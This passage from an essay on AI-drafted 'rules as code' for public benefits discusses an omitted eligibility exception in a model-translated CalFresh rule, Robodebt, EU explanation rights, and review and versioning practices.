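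The closest study is *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center. Researchers had commercial models turn the rules of two US benefit programmes, SNAP (food assistance) and Medicaid (health cover), into summaries, pseudocode and code. According to the Digital Government Hub's summary, the models did better with detailed prompts and simple policies, and web-based chatbots sometimes gave wrong information confidently. The researchers concluded that people must review the output and that accuracy and fairness matter more than efficiency when benefits are at stake. The first experiments ran from June to September 2024, so newer models may need less help with complex policies.

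### A missing exception

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, had OpenAI's o1 translate the regulations for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. They first published the work in December 2025. Each rule is stored with the provision it came from, and this one cites §63-409.111:

```
Implies(GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize),
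        Not(Applicant_Eligible))
```

The paper reproduces a hearing decision that applies this provision. A man who lived alone lost his benefits because his gross income, $2,678.41 a month, was too high. The decision mentions that the gross income limit doesn't apply to households with an elderly or disabled member. The printed rule has no such exception, and because SMT rules are monotonic, no other rule can add one. The missing exception made no difference in this case because the man was neither elderly nor disabled.

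Suppose a county used this rule to decide claims, which Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla don't propose. Rosa, an invented applicant, is 68, lives alone and has a gross income of $2,200 a month. The limit for one person was $1,354 at the time of the hearing, or $2,082 under a more generous scheme. Rosa has high medical bills and would qualify under the tests that do apply to her. The program refuses her claim, and the notice gives gross income above the limit for a household of one as the reason.

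The county answers to Rosa because the law gives it the power to decide her claim. She can request a state hearing, where the judge applies the regulations, not the program, and she doesn't have to find out who made the mistake. The man from Target requested his hearing six days after the notice and kept his benefits while he waited, though he might have had to repay them if he lost.

Within the county, the engineer may have given the model one provision at a time, so its input never included the exception. The reviewer may have approved the rule after comparing it only with the provision it cites. Both could face consequences at work, but an employer is normally legally liable for such errors.

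The county may have a claim against the model's supplier if the contract promised accurate translations. A supplier that sold access to a general-purpose model probably made no such promise. Rosa would have little chance of winning a claim against the supplier. In the EU, for instance, the 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not a lost benefit.

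A successful hearing would restore only Rosa's benefits. The county would still have to correct the rule and find everyone else it had wrongly refused, which is much easier if it recorded which version of which rule produced each decision.

### Would the accountability check find the error?

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla designed their system to check the reasons an agency gives for a decision. The model translates the agency's notice into logic, using the same atoms as the regulations. A solver then tests whether the regulations, the facts, the notice and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, the solver returns a small set of conflicting rules, and the stored citations show which provisions are involved.

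They tested it on 50 hearing decisions, ten for each of five subjects such as income and residency. They created a faulty version of each case by keeping the explanation and reversing the outcome, so that an applicant whose income was too high became "eligible". The system classified about 98% of the original and reversed cases correctly. It was less accurate at naming the provisions involved, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

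The reversed cases are easy to detect because the notice contradicts itself. If it gives excess income as a reason for refusal and the income is too high, a finding of "eligible" can't be true, whatever the regulations require. The test doesn't show how often the system would catch a notice that sounds right but misstates the law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that their constructed cases are simpler than real decisions, which often involve several provisions and some discretion.

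Rosa's notice would pass the check. It gives the same reason as the stored rule, that her income is over the limit, and the outcome is a refusal, so the solver would find no contradiction and report that the explanation can serve as a legally admissible justification. The check could help her only if someone had first noticed the missing exception and corrected the rule.

### Robodebt: the same problem with human authors

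Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a whole agency relies on a wrong rule. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared people's annual tax records with the income they had reported while on benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but where the government had no fortnightly figures, it used an average:

```
assumed income per fortnight = annual income / 26
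```

For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. The formula would spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, giving A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported no income. She would then be told that she owed money, and would have to find old payslips to disprove it.

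People wrote this rule, and the software applied it as they intended. A proof that the code matched its specification would have succeeded even though the specification was unlawful. According to the Royal Commission that reported on the scheme in 2023, government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't accord with the legislation. From 2017, some tribunal members rejected debts based on averaging in individual cases, but the department neither appealed those decisions nor stopped using the method.

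The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government repaid the money it had collected and bore the loss. If a language model had written the formula, officials could also have blamed the model, but the people who received the letters would have needed the same remedy.

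### Explanation and appeal in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. One exception covers decisions authorised by a law that also protects the person's interests. Other exceptions rest on a contract or on consent, and in those cases the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. These provisions apply whether a person or a model wrote the rules.

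An agency can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an official sign the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A solver's result that officials nearly always follow could also count as an automated decision.

People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. The Court said one option is to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. Formal rules make this easy. Under a European version of Rosa's rule, the agency could tell her that she would have passed the income test with $846 less a month. That would describe the program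 accurately but misstate the law. To contest the decision, she also needs to know which provision the rule came from and that the provision has an exception.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, once the rules for those systems apply. It is unclear whether this right covers a solver. The Act's preamble excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", which fits a program that officials wrote by hand. If a language model wrote the rules and an official approved them, lawyers could argue for or against applying the exclusion.

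### What a reviewer can find

Nguyen and colleagues reject full autonomy for this task and treat every generated rule as provisional until people have examined it. But reviewers also miss errors, as they did in the Wolfram Language test and with the gate that blocked lawful cabin upgrades.

Linking each rule to its source makes some errors easier to find. A reviewer who sees `[O] closeComplaint(X)` beside the words "may close" will probably notice the problem. The link helps less with omissions, because a missing rule has no link. In Rosa's case, the link could even reassure the reviewer, since the hearing decision summarises §63-409.111 the same way the rule does, as making any household above the limit ineligible. It would help more to list every sentence of the regulations with the rules that implement it, or a reason why none does. The sentence about elderly and disabled people would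 then appear with nothing beside it.

A test case with a 68-year-old applicant would also expose the missing exception, if someone thought to include one. Cristani and colleagues warn that coders tend to leave out exceptions that seem obvious to them. They suggest assigning specific team members to look for such exceptions.

Review time is limited, so it should go where models are weakest. Nguyen and colleagues found automated formalization most reliable for norms with explicit triggering conditions, so those need less attention than the four hard kinds of provision. Applicants can also help with review if they see the rule in words they understand. GovCMS put plain-English statements of the rules on its results pages so that users could see how the program had reached an outcome.

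### Who approves a change?

GovCMS's platform lets agencies give each coded rule start and end dates and keep the old versions, so an appeal about July 2020 can still use that year's income limits. A version history doesn't show whether anyone with authority approved a rule, though. A fuller record for the corrected rule might look like this:

```
rule:         gross income test, version 5
sources:      §63-409.111; exceptions for elderly and disabled members
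              and for categorically eligible households
drafted by:   language model, with its version and the prompt
approved by:  benefits lawyer, after 40 test cases
in force:     1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027
```

Whoever may choose the reading should also approve changes to it:

| What changed | What needs approval again | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation | Rules for the amended provision, and others that share its atoms | Benefits lawyer |
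| A court's reading of the same text | Rules that use the rejected reading | Benefits lawyer |
| The yearly income limit | The new figure and its dates | Benefits official |
| The model that writes the rules | Nothing, until it rewrites a rule | Benefits lawyer, for each rewritten rule |
| The model that extracts facts from applications | The extraction step, on old cases with known facts | Benefits official and engineer |

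When a new model rewrites a rule, a solver can find the cases where the old and new versions differ, and the lawyer can concentrate on those. A solver can't make this comparison when the model that extracts the facts is replaced, because no rule has changed. Suppose the county has corrected the rule, and a new extraction model then fails to record the applicant's age on scanned forms. The program would refuse Rosa again, and the version history of the rules would show no change since her last approval.
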